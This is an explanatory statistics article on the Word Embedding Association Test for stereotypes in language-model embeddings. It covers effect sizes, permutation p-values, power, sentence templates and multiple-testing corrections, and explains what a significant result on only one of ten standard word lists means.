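# When a bias test finds an association in only one of several standard word lists

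## The word embedding association test and its ten standard word lists

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for stereotypes in the vectors a language model uses to represent words. A researcher chooses two sets of target words, such as first names common among European Americans and first names common among African Americans, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The test measures whether one set of names is closer to the pleasant words, relative to the unpleasant ones, than the other set is. The four sets together form a word list. Ten such lists, WEAT 1 to WEAT 10, have been standard since 2017, and researchers usually run several of them on the same model.

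The lists do not always give the same result. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran all ten on seven models, including RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Three of the lists (WEAT 3, 4 and 5) compare European American names with African American names and pleasant words with unpleasant ones. RoBERTa's p-value was .027 on WEAT 3, below the customary threshold of .05, but .19 on WEAT 4 and .25 on WEAT 5. An auditor who ran only one of these lists would report a racial association in RoBERTa if it was WEAT 3, but not if it was WEAT 4 or 5. A significant result on only one list in a battery is an isolated detection. It may come from chance, from tests too weak to pick up a real association on the other lists, from the particular words used, from the geometry of the model's vectors, or from an association that is real but narrow. Telling these apart requires some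 knowledge of what the test computes.

### Embeddings, cosines and the human test behind the lists

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word in a model. GloVe, the system behind the best-known WEAT results, gives each word 300 numbers. It derives them from counts of which words occur within ten words of each other in a very large body of text, so words that appear near the same words end up with similar vectors. If the vector for "rose" lies near the vector for "love", that is because of how people write, since nobody labels roses as pleasant for the program.

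GloVe and word2vec store one fixed vector per word. Later models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, so researchers who want a single vector must choose how to derive it. Ono and colleagues collected up to 20 Wikipedia sentences containing the word and averaged its vectors across them.

WEAT measures closeness by cosine similarity. For two vectors x and y with n numbers each,

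$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors do not affect it.

Most of the word lists come from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological procedure that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. People sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. They are faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do, and the difference in speed is the measure of association.

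In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the implicit association test to word vectors, creating the word embedding association test (WEAT). They replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and kept the psychologists' words. They point out that scores from the two tests are not on a common scale, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words, not people.

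### The formulas

Call the two target sets X and Y, with equally many words in each, and the two attribute sets A and B. The first step is to score every target word w by its mean cosine with A minus its mean cosine with B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the word leans towards A. Since A and B stay the same throughout a test, s(w) will do as a short form. The test statistic adds up the scores in X and subtracts the scores in Y:

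$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

The effect size d puts the same comparison on a standard scale. It is the mean score in X, m(X), minus the mean score in Y, m(Y), divided by the standard deviation σ of the scores over all target words:

$$d=\frac{m(X)-m(Y)}{\sigma}$$

Papers often interpret d using the conventions for Cohen's d, a common effect size in psychology, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But WEAT's d only loosely resembles Cohen's d, which divides by the spread within the groups, because the spread in WEAT's denominator also includes the gap between the two sets. This limits WEAT's d to a maximum just under 2 (1.94 with eight words per set), which it reaches when all words in X share one score and all words in Y share another.

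The significance test is a permutation test. It pools the target words, deals them out again into two sets of equal size in every possible way, and recomputes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that do better than the real one:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of splits with }S>S_{\text{real}}}{\text{number of all splits}}$$

Caliskan and colleagues describe the permutation test as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words. The test is one-sided, so the researcher names the expected direction beforehand, and a strong association in the opposite direction gives a p-value near 1. The p-value applies to the words on the list and does not measure how a model treats people.

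### A worked example with four target words

Suppose X contains "rose" and "tulip", Y contains "wasp" and "flea", A contains "love" and "peace", and B contains "filth" and "poison". The cosines below are invented.

| Target word | love | peace | filth | poison | s(w, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 |
| tulip | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
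| wasp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 |
| flea | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |

The test statistic is (0.30 + 0.20) − (−0.20 − 0.10) = 0.80. The flowers have a mean score of 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.238, so d = 0.40 / 0.238 = 1.68, which is close to the maximum of 1.73 for two words in each group.

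Four words can be split into a first pair and a second pair in six ways, which give S values of 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.80. The real split gives the highest value, 0.80. The formula's strict inequality counts only splits with a higher S, so p = 0, which is absurd for a test on four words. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, therefore count ties as well. This includes the real split in the count, so p = 1/6, or .17. Since p can't be lower than that with two words per set, no result can reach .05, whatever the cosines are.

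Caliskan and colleagues calculated the 2017 p-values another way. They drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the resulting S values and took the p-value from its tail, as May and colleagues report from the replication files. Fitting a normal curve to the six values above gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.476. The observed 0.80 is 1.68 standard deviations above the mean, so p is about .046. The normal approximation therefore makes the toy data significant, although they are far from significant under an exact count.

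The choice matters less on the real lists because the number of possible splits rises steeply with the number of words. Six target words per set allow 924 splits, eight allow 12,870 and sixteen allow about 601 million. May and colleagues use every split when there are 100,000 or fewer and a random sample when there are more.

### The ten lists and their 2017 results

Caliskan and colleagues ran the ten lists on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words and punctuation marks from the web. The table gives their results, with most p-values rounded up to a power of ten.

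| List | Target sets X / Y | Attribute sets A / B | Words per target set | Words per attribute set | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 1 | Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| WEAT 2 | Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| WEAT 3 | European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
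| WEAT 4 | European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
| WEAT 5 | European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| WEAT 6 | Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| WEAT 7 | Math / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 | .018 |
| WEAT 8 | Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
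| WEAT 9 | Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| WEAT 10 | Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

All ten results were significant, and even the smallest effect size, for math versus arts, was above 1. The p-values also depend on the size of the lists. WEAT 1 and WEAT 4 have the same effect size, 1.50, but WEAT 1 has 50 target words while WEAT 4 has 32, and its p-value is about a thousand times smaller.

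WEAT 1 and 2 are not about social groups. Greenwald and colleagues had used flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons because preferences about them are nearly universal and uncontroversial, and Caliskan and colleagues started with them for the same reason. They can serve here as positive controls, tests whose answer is known in advance. If WEAT shows no link between flowers and pleasantness in a model, there is reason to doubt that the test works on that model before drawing any conclusion about race or gender.

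WEAT 3, 4 and 5 test the same racial stereotype with different words. The names in WEAT 3 come from the 1998 psychology paper, which had 50 per group. Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 of the African American names because they were too rare in the GloVe text, then removed 18 European American names at random to keep the groups equal in size. WEAT 4 uses the same 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words as WEAT 3 but takes its names from a field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and found that those with European American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. WEAT 5 keeps the names of WEAT 4 but uses a later set of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words.

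WEAT 7 and 8 are even more alike. Both test whether male terms are associated with a technical subject and female terms with the arts. They share seven of the eight arts words (WEAT 8 has "Shakespeare" where WEAT 7 has "sculpture") and five of the eight words for each gender. The main difference is that WEAT 7 uses math words such as "algebra" and "geometry", while WEAT 8 uses science words such as "physics" and "NASA".

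Each of the remaining three lists tests a stereotype that no other standard list covers. WEAT 6 also concerns gender, but it tests whether men are associated with careers and women with family. WEAT 9 is the only list on illness, and WEAT 10 is the only one on age. When one of these three lists alone gives a significant result, none of the other nine can confirm it.

These results set the expectation that the lists agree. Caliskan and colleagues stressed that they had replicated every association they tried from the psychological test. But in their supplement, they repeated the analysis on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, a smaller body of text, and only nine of the ten lists again gave significant results. WEAT 10 did not (d = −0.08, p = .57), which they attributed to its few target words and the rarity of names like Ethel and Mortimer in the news. The choice of lists also favoured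 agreement, since all of them came from research that had found an effect in people. None compared groups that should have shown no association. Later work on other models found much more disagreement, even between lists for the same stereotype.

The standard word lists also vary somewhat, so two papers that report a result on "WEAT 8" may have tested different words. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, print a version of WEAT 8 that reuses the arts and gender words of WEAT 7, and a version of WEAT 10 with the 25-word attribute sets in place of the original eight-word sets.

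### From words to sentences

May and colleagues adapted the test for models that represent whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each WEAT word into short template sentences that carry little meaning of their own, such as "This is Adam." or "Adam is here." The model turns each sentence into one vector, and the formulas are unchanged. WEAT 3 has eight templates per name, so a set of 32 names becomes 256 sentences. May and colleagues also wrote new lists, including one for the angry black woman stereotype, but the original ten remained the core of the battery.

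In 2026 researchers still use these tests to compare debiasing methods, to study generative models such as Mistral-7B, and to support findings about behaviour. Hodel and colleagues studied generative models using next-word probabilities instead of cosines, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used the tests to support its behavioural findings for job postings. Debiasing papers often report only an average. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) gives one mean SEAT effect size each for gender, race and religion. For gender in BERT, the mean was 0.62 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.25 after their method. A mean of 0.25 over three lists could come from three weak associations of that size, or from one of 0.75 and two of zero.

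## What a significant result on one word list means

RoBERTa's p-value of .027 on WEAT 3 means only that about 2.7% of random splits of the 64 names into two sets of 32 would separate the sets at least as well as the real division into European American and African American names.

The null hypothesis is that, with the embedding and attribute words held fixed, the target words are exchangeable between X and Y. If so, knowing which set a target word belongs to doesn't help predict its score. Caliskan and colleagues word the hypothesis less formally, as no difference between the target sets in their relative similarity to the attribute sets. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis for those words in that embedding.

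In a psychology experiment, the participants are a sample, so a small p-value is also evidence about people who did not take part. WEAT has no participants. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the WEAT paper, compared the test to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the training text, with no way to observe how those people vary. The p-value reflects only variation between target words.

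The p-value by itself does not support conclusions about other names, because psychologists chose the names on the list rather than drawing them at random. It also does not apply to another training run, which would produce different vectors. The result depends on the choice of attribute words too. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that with contrived attribute sets, virtually any word can come out as gender-biased relative to another. Nor does the p-value show how a system that uses the vectors will behave. WEAT began as an indicator of bias, and researchers only later turned it into a predictor, "via a somewhat muddy logical journey", according to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

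### How large an effect has to be

Whether a given effect size is significant depends almost entirely on the number of target words. With n words in each set, there are 2n scores. Reshuffling moves the words between the sets but leaves their scores alone, so the overall mean m and the standard deviation σ are the same for every split. Drawing n of the 2n scores at random gives a set X whose mean has the variance

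$$\operatorname{Var}\,m(X)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{2n}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}$$

The bracket is the usual correction for drawing without replacement, here half of a finite stock. The words left over form Y, so a high mean in X forces an equally low mean in Y, and the difference m(X) − m(Y) is twice the distance of m(X) from m. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, which gives 2σ²/n. Dividing the difference by σ turns it into d, so under reshuffling

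$$\operatorname{SD}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The standard deviation of d over all splits is exactly √(2/n) if σ is the unbiased estimate, which divides by 2n − 1. According to May and colleagues, the 2017 calculations used that version. The values of d roughly follow a normal curve, and 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. An effect must therefore be at least about 1.645 × √(2/n) to be significant in a one-sided test at .05.

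| Lists | Words per target set (n) | SD of d under reshuffling | Smallest significant d | p if d = 0.7 | Power if the true d is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 3 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.41 | .003 | 88% |
| WEAT 1, 2 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | .007 | 80% |
| WEAT 4, 5 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.58 | .024 | 63% |
| WEAT 6, 7, 8, 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.82 | .081 | 40% |
| WEAT 9 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.95 | .11 | 33% |

The formula fits the 2017 results well. On WEAT 7, d was 1.06 with eight words per set. That is 2.12 standard deviations, which gives p = .017. Caliskan and colleagues reported .018, and May and colleagues, who counted every split, got .016 on the same vectors. The other nine p-values also match once rounded up to a power of ten. For WEAT 3, for example, the formula gives about 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the published figure is 10⁻⁸.

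*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out that in permutation tests of this kind, a larger effect is not always more significant. In the 2017 results, WEAT 6 had the largest effect of the ten tests but a far higher p-value than WEAT 3, which has four times as many names.

### Equal associations, unequal results

If a model had an effect size of 0.7 on all ten lists, the results would be significant on WEAT 1 to 5 but not on WEAT 6 to 10. An auditor who looked only at the p-values would conclude that the model had picked up a racial stereotype but none about gender, illness or age, even though the test measured all ten associations as equally strong.

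An equally strong association on every list can be significant on only one, because the lists contain different numbers of target words. If d is 0.45 on every list, WEAT 3 is significant (p = .036), WEAT 1 and 2 fall just short (p = .056), and the others are far from significant.

Results also vary with the words that happen to be on the list. The last column of the table therefore gives the approximate probability of a significant result, or power, assuming that each list is a random sample from a larger stock of suitable words with a true effect of 0.7. For a list with eight words per set, the power is only 40%. If the three gender lists, WEAT 6, 7 and 8, are treated as independent (a simplification, since WEAT 7 and 8 share most of their words), there is a 6% chance that all three give a significant result and a 22% chance that none does. The most likely outcome, at 43%, is exactly one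 significant result. A real and fairly strong association would therefore often be significant on only one of the three lists. May and colleagues argue against concluding that there is no bias when a test finds no evidence of it.

A significant association on one word list and a non-significant one on another do not establish that a model links men with science but not with mathematics, because the difference between the two results may not itself be significant. The statistician Gelman (2005) warned against interpreting such differences without testing them, and later published the argument with Hal Stern. In *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (2016), he illustrates it with two-sided p-values of .005 and .2, which look very different. They correspond to z-scores (distances from zero in standard errors) of 2.8 and 1.3. For two independent experiments with equal standard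 errors, the difference is 1.5 with a standard error of 1.4, which is consistent with noise.

The same arithmetic applies to word lists. If one list with eight words per set gives d = 0.9 and another gives 0.5, the first is significant (p = .036) and the second is not (p = .16). But the difference between them is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.71. Two such lists would have to differ by roughly 1.4 for the difference to be significant, which is a lot given that d cannot reach 2.

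RoBERTa's p-values on the three race lists, .027, .19 and .25, correspond to one-sided z-scores of about 1.93, 0.88 and 0.67. The largest difference between these scores is about 1.25, with a standard error of 1.4, or somewhat less because some names appear on more than one list. These figures give no good reason to think that the association on WEAT 3 differs from those on WEAT 4 and 5, let alone to look for a cause. Other evidence might, such as a demonstration that particular words drive the result.

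### More sentences, but no new names

A longer list would increase the test's low power. SEAT appears to provide one because it counts every template sentence as a separate item. Eight names in eight templates give 64 items per set, which lowers the effect size needed for significance from 0.82 to about 0.29.

But there are still only eight names. "This is Amy." and "Amy is here." are two measurements of the same name, and if the model's vector for Amy leans towards family words, all eight sentences about Amy will probably lean that way too. The permutation test doesn't account for this because it shuffles sentences individually, putting some of Amy's sentences in one set and some in the other. Such splits tend to average out the differences between names, which makes the real grouping look more exceptional than it is.

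The size of the error depends on how much the templates matter. If they make no difference, each name's eight sentences have identical scores. The sentence-level d then varies by chance about as much as it would with eight names, with a standard deviation near 0.5 instead of the 0.18 used in the test. It would exceed the threshold of 0.29 by chance about 28% of the time instead of 5%. The usual threshold would be right if scores varied so much between templates that a name's sentences had nothing in common. Real models lie between these two extremes.

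As this would suggest, May and colleagues found more significant results with sentences than with single words, but usually smaller effects. For example, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Google built to represent whole sentences as vectors, had an effect on WEAT 3 of 0.52 with words and 0.32 with sentences. Only the smaller effect was significant at the .01 level they used, because the threshold from the formula is 0.58 for 32 names and 0.21 for 256 sentences. That effect was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

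Repetition does not explain everything, however, because in some cases using sentences changed the measured association itself. On WEAT 1 (flowers and insects), the effect rose from 0.22 with words to 0.62 with sentences in BERT, and from 0.20 to 0.81 in GPT. Both models were built to process running text, so they may handle single words poorly.

A researcher can easily fix the significance test by averaging each name's score over its templates first, or by keeping all of a name's sentences together when reshuffling. Either way, the number of names again determines the threshold for significance. Templates can still make each name's score more reliable, but they cannot show whether a ninth name would score like the first eight.

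### A relative result

A positive d shows that X leans further towards A than Y does, but not that X is closer to A than to B or that Y is closer to B than to A. The Multilevel Embedding Association Test in *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) therefore adds a separate effect size for each target set to the usual d. Each new effect size is the set's mean cosine with the A words minus its mean cosine with the B words, divided by the standard deviation over all attribute words. Its significance test reshuffles the attribute words, not the target words. The method also reports the four mean cosines.

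In WEAT 10, for example, young people's names and old people's names are both significantly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones in GloVe. The young names have a mean cosine of .20 with the pleasant words and .11 with the unpleasant ones, and the old names have .07 and .02. The d of 1.21 can seem to show that the old names are unpleasant, but it reflects the young names' stronger lean toward pleasant.

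The table gives the separate effects for all ten lists in GloVe. A positive number means the set is nearer to the first attribute set, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

| List | First attribute set | X alone | Y alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 1 | Pleasant | Flowers 0.60* | Insects −0.69* |
| WEAT 2 | Pleasant | Instruments 1.15* | Weapons −0.59* |
| WEAT 3 | Pleasant | European American names 0.46 | African American names −0.31 |
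| WEAT 4 | Pleasant | European American names 0.35 | African American names −0.39 |
| WEAT 5 | Pleasant | European American names 1.12* | African American names 0.63 |
| WEAT 6 | Career | Male names 0.31 | Female names −1.39* |
| WEAT 7 | Male terms | Math 0.38 | Arts −0.33 |
| WEAT 8 | Male terms | Science 0.83* | Arts −0.05 |
| WEAT 9 | Temporary | Mental disease −0.65 | Physical disease −1.20* |
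| WEAT 10 | Pleasant | Young names 1.09* | Old names 0.94* |

Only the two lists unrelated to social groups show the pattern most readers would assume, in which each set of words is significantly associated with a different attribute. On WEAT 6, female names are strongly associated with family, but male names are not significantly associated with career. On WEAT 9, both kinds of disease are more associated with the permanent words than the temporary ones, so the usual summary that mental disease is "associated with temporary" would be wrong if taken literally.

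Results without asterisks need the same caution as any other non-significant result. The effect size needed for significance here depends on the number of words in each attribute set, and is about 0.47 for 25 words and 0.82 for eight. European American names on WEAT 3 fall just short of the 25-word threshold, at 0.46. African American names on WEAT 5 have a separate effect of 0.63 towards pleasant, which would be significant with 25 words per set but is not with eight.

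The cosines behind a significant result can also be very close together. On WEAT 7, math words have a mean cosine of .10 with male terms and .09 with female terms, while arts words have .23 and .24. These differences of one hundredth are enough for an effect size (d) above 1, because d measures the gap relative to the spread of the word scores, which is also tiny. Wolfe and colleagues consider this sensitivity a strength of WEAT, but say it can mislead readers about the size and direction of an association. They also note that African American names have mean cosines between −.01 and .02 with every attribute set on the race lists, and suspect that these names were too rare in the training text. If so, part of the racial result reflects GloVe's poorly trained vectors for the names.

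### Associations in the unexpected direction

The standard test is one-sided, so a model with the opposite association appears in a table of significant results as "no detection", the same as a model with no association.

For example, May and colleagues tested ELMo, a 2018 model that computes a word's vector from its sentence. On WEAT 3, they found an effect of −0.40 with single words and −0.38 with sentences, meaning that African American names were closer to pleasant words than European American names were. The p-values were .95 and 1. If the researchers had predicted the opposite direction beforehand, the p-values would have been about .05 for words and about .00001 for sentences. The p-value for sentences is far too small because the test counts 256 sentences as 256 independent names. With 32 names, an effect of that size gives about .06. The evidence for a reversed association in ELMo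 is therefore borderline, but no weaker than much of the evidence offered for associations in the expected direction.

A two-sided test would detect associations in both directions but raise the thresholds to 0.49 for 32 words per set, 0.69 for 16 and 0.98 for eight. A simpler precaution is to report d with its sign for every list. If one list in a battery is significant and the other nine are not, the interpretation depends heavily on whether those nine effects are small and positive, scattered around zero, or negative.

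### Whether averaging creates false confidence

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) raise a more basic objection in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*. WEAT averages the cosines for each target word, then runs its significance test on the averages as if they were the raw data. In their view, this discards information about how many cosines went into each average and how widely they varied, and so creates false confidence.

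To demonstrate this, they simulated data with no bias. They used two target sets and two attribute sets of eight words each, and drew all 256 cosines from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of .08, roughly what they had observed among neutral words. One example, which they picked because it was unusual, had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value in the permutation test. When they plotted its individual cosines, they saw no clear bias. A t-test on the raw cosines with the A words gave p = .02, more than ten times the permutation test's value, and one on the cosines with the B words gave p = .22. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and reported that around 38% of the samples had an effect at least as extreme as 1.27.

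That last figure does not fit the set-up they describe. If all cosines are independent draws from one distribution, the 16 word scores are exchangeable, so a permutation test gives false detections at its nominal rate. By the formula above, d has a standard deviation of 0.5 with eight words per set, so an effect beyond 1.27 in either direction should occur in about 1% of samples. The hand-picked example shows that such samples exist, but not that they are common.

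The objection applies more strongly to the effect size. Suppose two target sets differ by .02 in their mean relative cosine, and individual cosines vary independently with a standard deviation of .08. With eight words per attribute set, d is about 0.5. With 25, d rises to about 0.8 for the same underlying difference, because the word scores are less noisy and the denominator shrinks. A "large" d can therefore be partly due to long attribute lists. Averaging also removes the spread across attribute words, which one would need to estimate the result for a different set of pleasant words.

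Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose an alternative, a hierarchical Bayesian model that treats each cosine as a separate data point. For each target word, it estimates the mean distance to four kinds of attributes: those the stereotype links to the word, those from a different stereotype, neutral words about people, and neutral words about other things. It assumes that the estimates for different target words come from a common distribution, so estimates for words with few data points draw partly on data from the other words. The model produces a range of plausible values for each word and for the whole list, rather than classifying the result as significant or not.

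These ranges were wide. On WEAT 7, in vectors trained on Reddit posts, the authors saw no reason to believe there was a systematic difference. Most of the list's words were missing from the other two embeddings. On WEAT 1, the stereotypically linked words were somewhat closer than the others in all three embeddings, but the difference from neutral words was very small, and the neutral words about people were the furthest away.

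The comparison with neutral words is valuable because WEAT has no such baseline. But the finding on WEAT 1 raises a doubt about the alternative method. Flowers and insects are the positive control, and a method that finds little there may be too insensitive to find much anywhere. The authors compared the groups by checking whether their ranges overlapped, which they call a crude approximation, and two ranges can overlap even when the difference between the groups is well established. WEAT's significance test also checks only whether flowers and insects are ordered as expected, so a small but consistent difference is enough for significance. The Bayesian model instead estimates how far apart the distances are, and in GloVe they differ by only a few hundredths of a cosine.

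## The chance of a false detection when many lists are tested

A p-value below .05 on a single list would be fairly surprising in a model with no associations. In a battery of ten lists, one such p-value is much less surprising. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that all ten find nothing is .95¹⁰, or 60%. The remaining 40% is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false detection. The probability of exactly one is

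$$10\times .05\times .95^{9}=.32$$

because any of the ten lists can give the false result while the other nine do not. When chance produces any detection at all in such a battery, it is an isolated one almost four times out of five.

| Independent tests at .05 | Expected false detections | Chance of at least one | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 14% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 26% | 23% |
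| 8 | 0.4 | 34% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 32% |
| 70 | 3.5 | 97% | 10% |

Six tests is a realistic number for gender alone, because May and colleagues wrote a second version of each of WEAT 6, 7 and 8, replacing first names with group terms such as "woman", or group terms with first names.

The standard lists are not independent, however, because WEAT 4 and 5 use the same names and WEAT 7 and 8 share most of their words. The overlap leaves the expected number of false detections at 0.5 but makes false detections more likely to occur together. In the extreme case where WEAT 4 and 5 always agreed, and WEAT 7 and 8 did too, the chance of at least one false detection would fall from 40% to 34%, and the chance of exactly one from 32% to 21%. The real figures probably lie in between.

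### Which tests belong to the family

The calculation has to include every test that could have produced the reported result. Ono and colleagues ran ten lists on seven models, for a total of 70 tests and an expected 3.5 false detections if no model has any association. Running ten lists on each layer of a 12-layer model makes 120 tests and six expected false detections. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the same chance result can appear in several of them and look like a replication. The calculation also has to include unpublished variants, such as a second way of averaging a word's vectors that the researcher tried and dropped.

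In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) raised the same problem for researchers who compare two algorithms on many datasets and count the significant differences. If the algorithms don't differ on any of 100 independent datasets, the chance of falsely claiming a difference on at least one is 99.4%.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model links men with careers, and commits to WEAT 6 before seeing any results, can ignore the other nine lists when calculating the chance of a false detection. This rarely applies to an isolated detection, because the auditor usually singles it out after seeing the results for all ten lists.

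Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, recommend choosing the metrics in advance for this reason. Their own case study shows how quickly the number of tests grows. They asked three models for advice in nine domains, using Chilean names that suggest high or low social status, and scored the answers on about ten metrics. Overall the effects were small and mostly not significant, but in the employment domain GPT-4o mini gave more positive answers to high-status names (d = 0.48, p < .001). Qwen-2.5 showed the opposite effect, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of individual words, but not across domains, models and metrics, so they rightly call the pattern across domains descriptive. The comparison by status alone involves roughly 270 tests, so a result would need a p-value of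 about .0002 to survive a Bonferroni correction.

### Three corrections applied to the same ten p-values

The table shows ten invented p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold each must meet under three common corrections. Only the smallest p-value is below .05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .008 | .005 | .0050 | .005 |
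| 2 | .07 | .005 | .0056 | .010 |
| 3 | .13 | .005 | .0063 | .015 |
| 4 | .21 | .005 | .0071 | .020 |
| 5 | .34 | .005 | .0083 | .025 |
| 6 | .45 | .005 | .0100 | .030 |
| 7 | .52 | .005 | .0125 | .035 |
| 8 | .68 | .005 | .0167 | .040 |
| 9 | .81 | .005 | .0250 | .045 |
| 10 | .93 | .005 | .0500 | .050 |

The Bonferroni method divides .05 by the number of tests, here ten, and counts a result as significant only if its p-value is at or below .005. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 10 × .005 = .05 however much the lists overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The smallest p-value, .008, is above .005, so none of the ten results is significant after the correction. Equivalently, one can multiply .008 by ten and report an adjusted p-value of .08, which is above .05.

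Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate, but it tests the p-values in order from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no greater than .05/10. If it passes, nine hypotheses remain, so the next p-value must be no greater than .05/9, the one after that no greater than .05/8, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Here the smallest p-value exceeds .05/10, so the procedure stops at the first step.

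The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false detections among all detections. It finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × .05/10 and counts ranks 1 through k as detections. Ten tests with no real associations should give about 10 × t p-values below any threshold t, so if k p-values lie below t, the estimated share of false ones is 10t/k. No p-value in the table meets its threshold, so this method also detects no associations.

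The three methods had to agree here. The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds never exceed .05, so if the other nine p-values are all above .05, only the smallest can pass, and its threshold is .05/10 under every method. The supposedly more lenient corrections are therefore no easier to pass when only one list has a p-value below .05.

Correction methods give different results when several lists show an association. If a model has an effect size of 0.7 on all ten lists, five are significant before correction: WEAT 3 (p = .003), WEAT 1 and 2 (.007), and WEAT 4 and 5 (.024). Bonferroni's and Holm's methods keep only WEAT 3, so a correction can make a broad association look as if it were limited to one list. The Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps all five, because the fifth p-value, .024, is below 5 × .05/10 = .025.

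A stricter threshold reduces statistical power proportionally more on short lists. Correcting for ten tests raises the effect size needed for significance to 0.64 on WEAT 3 and to 1.29 on a list with eight words per set. If the true effect size is 0.7, the chance of detecting it falls from 88% to 59% on WEAT 3 and from 40% to 12% on the shorter lists.

RoBERTa's p-value of .027 on WEAT 3 rises to .27 when adjusted for ten tests. Adjusting for only the three race lists still raises it to .08.

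### Corrections for overlapping tests

Bonferroni's method is valid for overlapping tests but can be stricter than necessary. If an auditor runs WEAT 3 on 12 nearly identical layers, the results amount to little more than one test, and dividing .05 by 12 throws away power. The maximum-statistic method, which the statisticians Westfall and Young developed, takes the overlap into account by reshuffling all the tests together:

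1. Split the 64 names at random into two sets of 32 and use the same split in every layer.
2. Compute d in each layer and divide it by its standard deviation under reshuffling, √(2/n), where n is the number of words per set. This puts lists of different lengths on one scale.
3. Write down only the largest of the 12 values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the value that only 5% of the maxima exceed.

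A layer is significant if its standardised effect exceeds that value. When the layers are identical, the maximum effect equals the effect in any one layer, and the threshold is 1.64, as for a single test. When the layers are unrelated, the threshold rises to 2.63, almost the same as Bonferroni's. When they are partly correlated, the method gives the right threshold between these two values without any estimate of how strong the correlation is.

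Reshuffling words jointly brings only a small gain across the ten standard lists. Names that appear in both WEAT 4 and WEAT 5 should be reshuffled together, but the flower and disease lists share no words, so the auditor has to reshuffle them separately. The method is much more useful when one list is tested on many layers or variants of a model.

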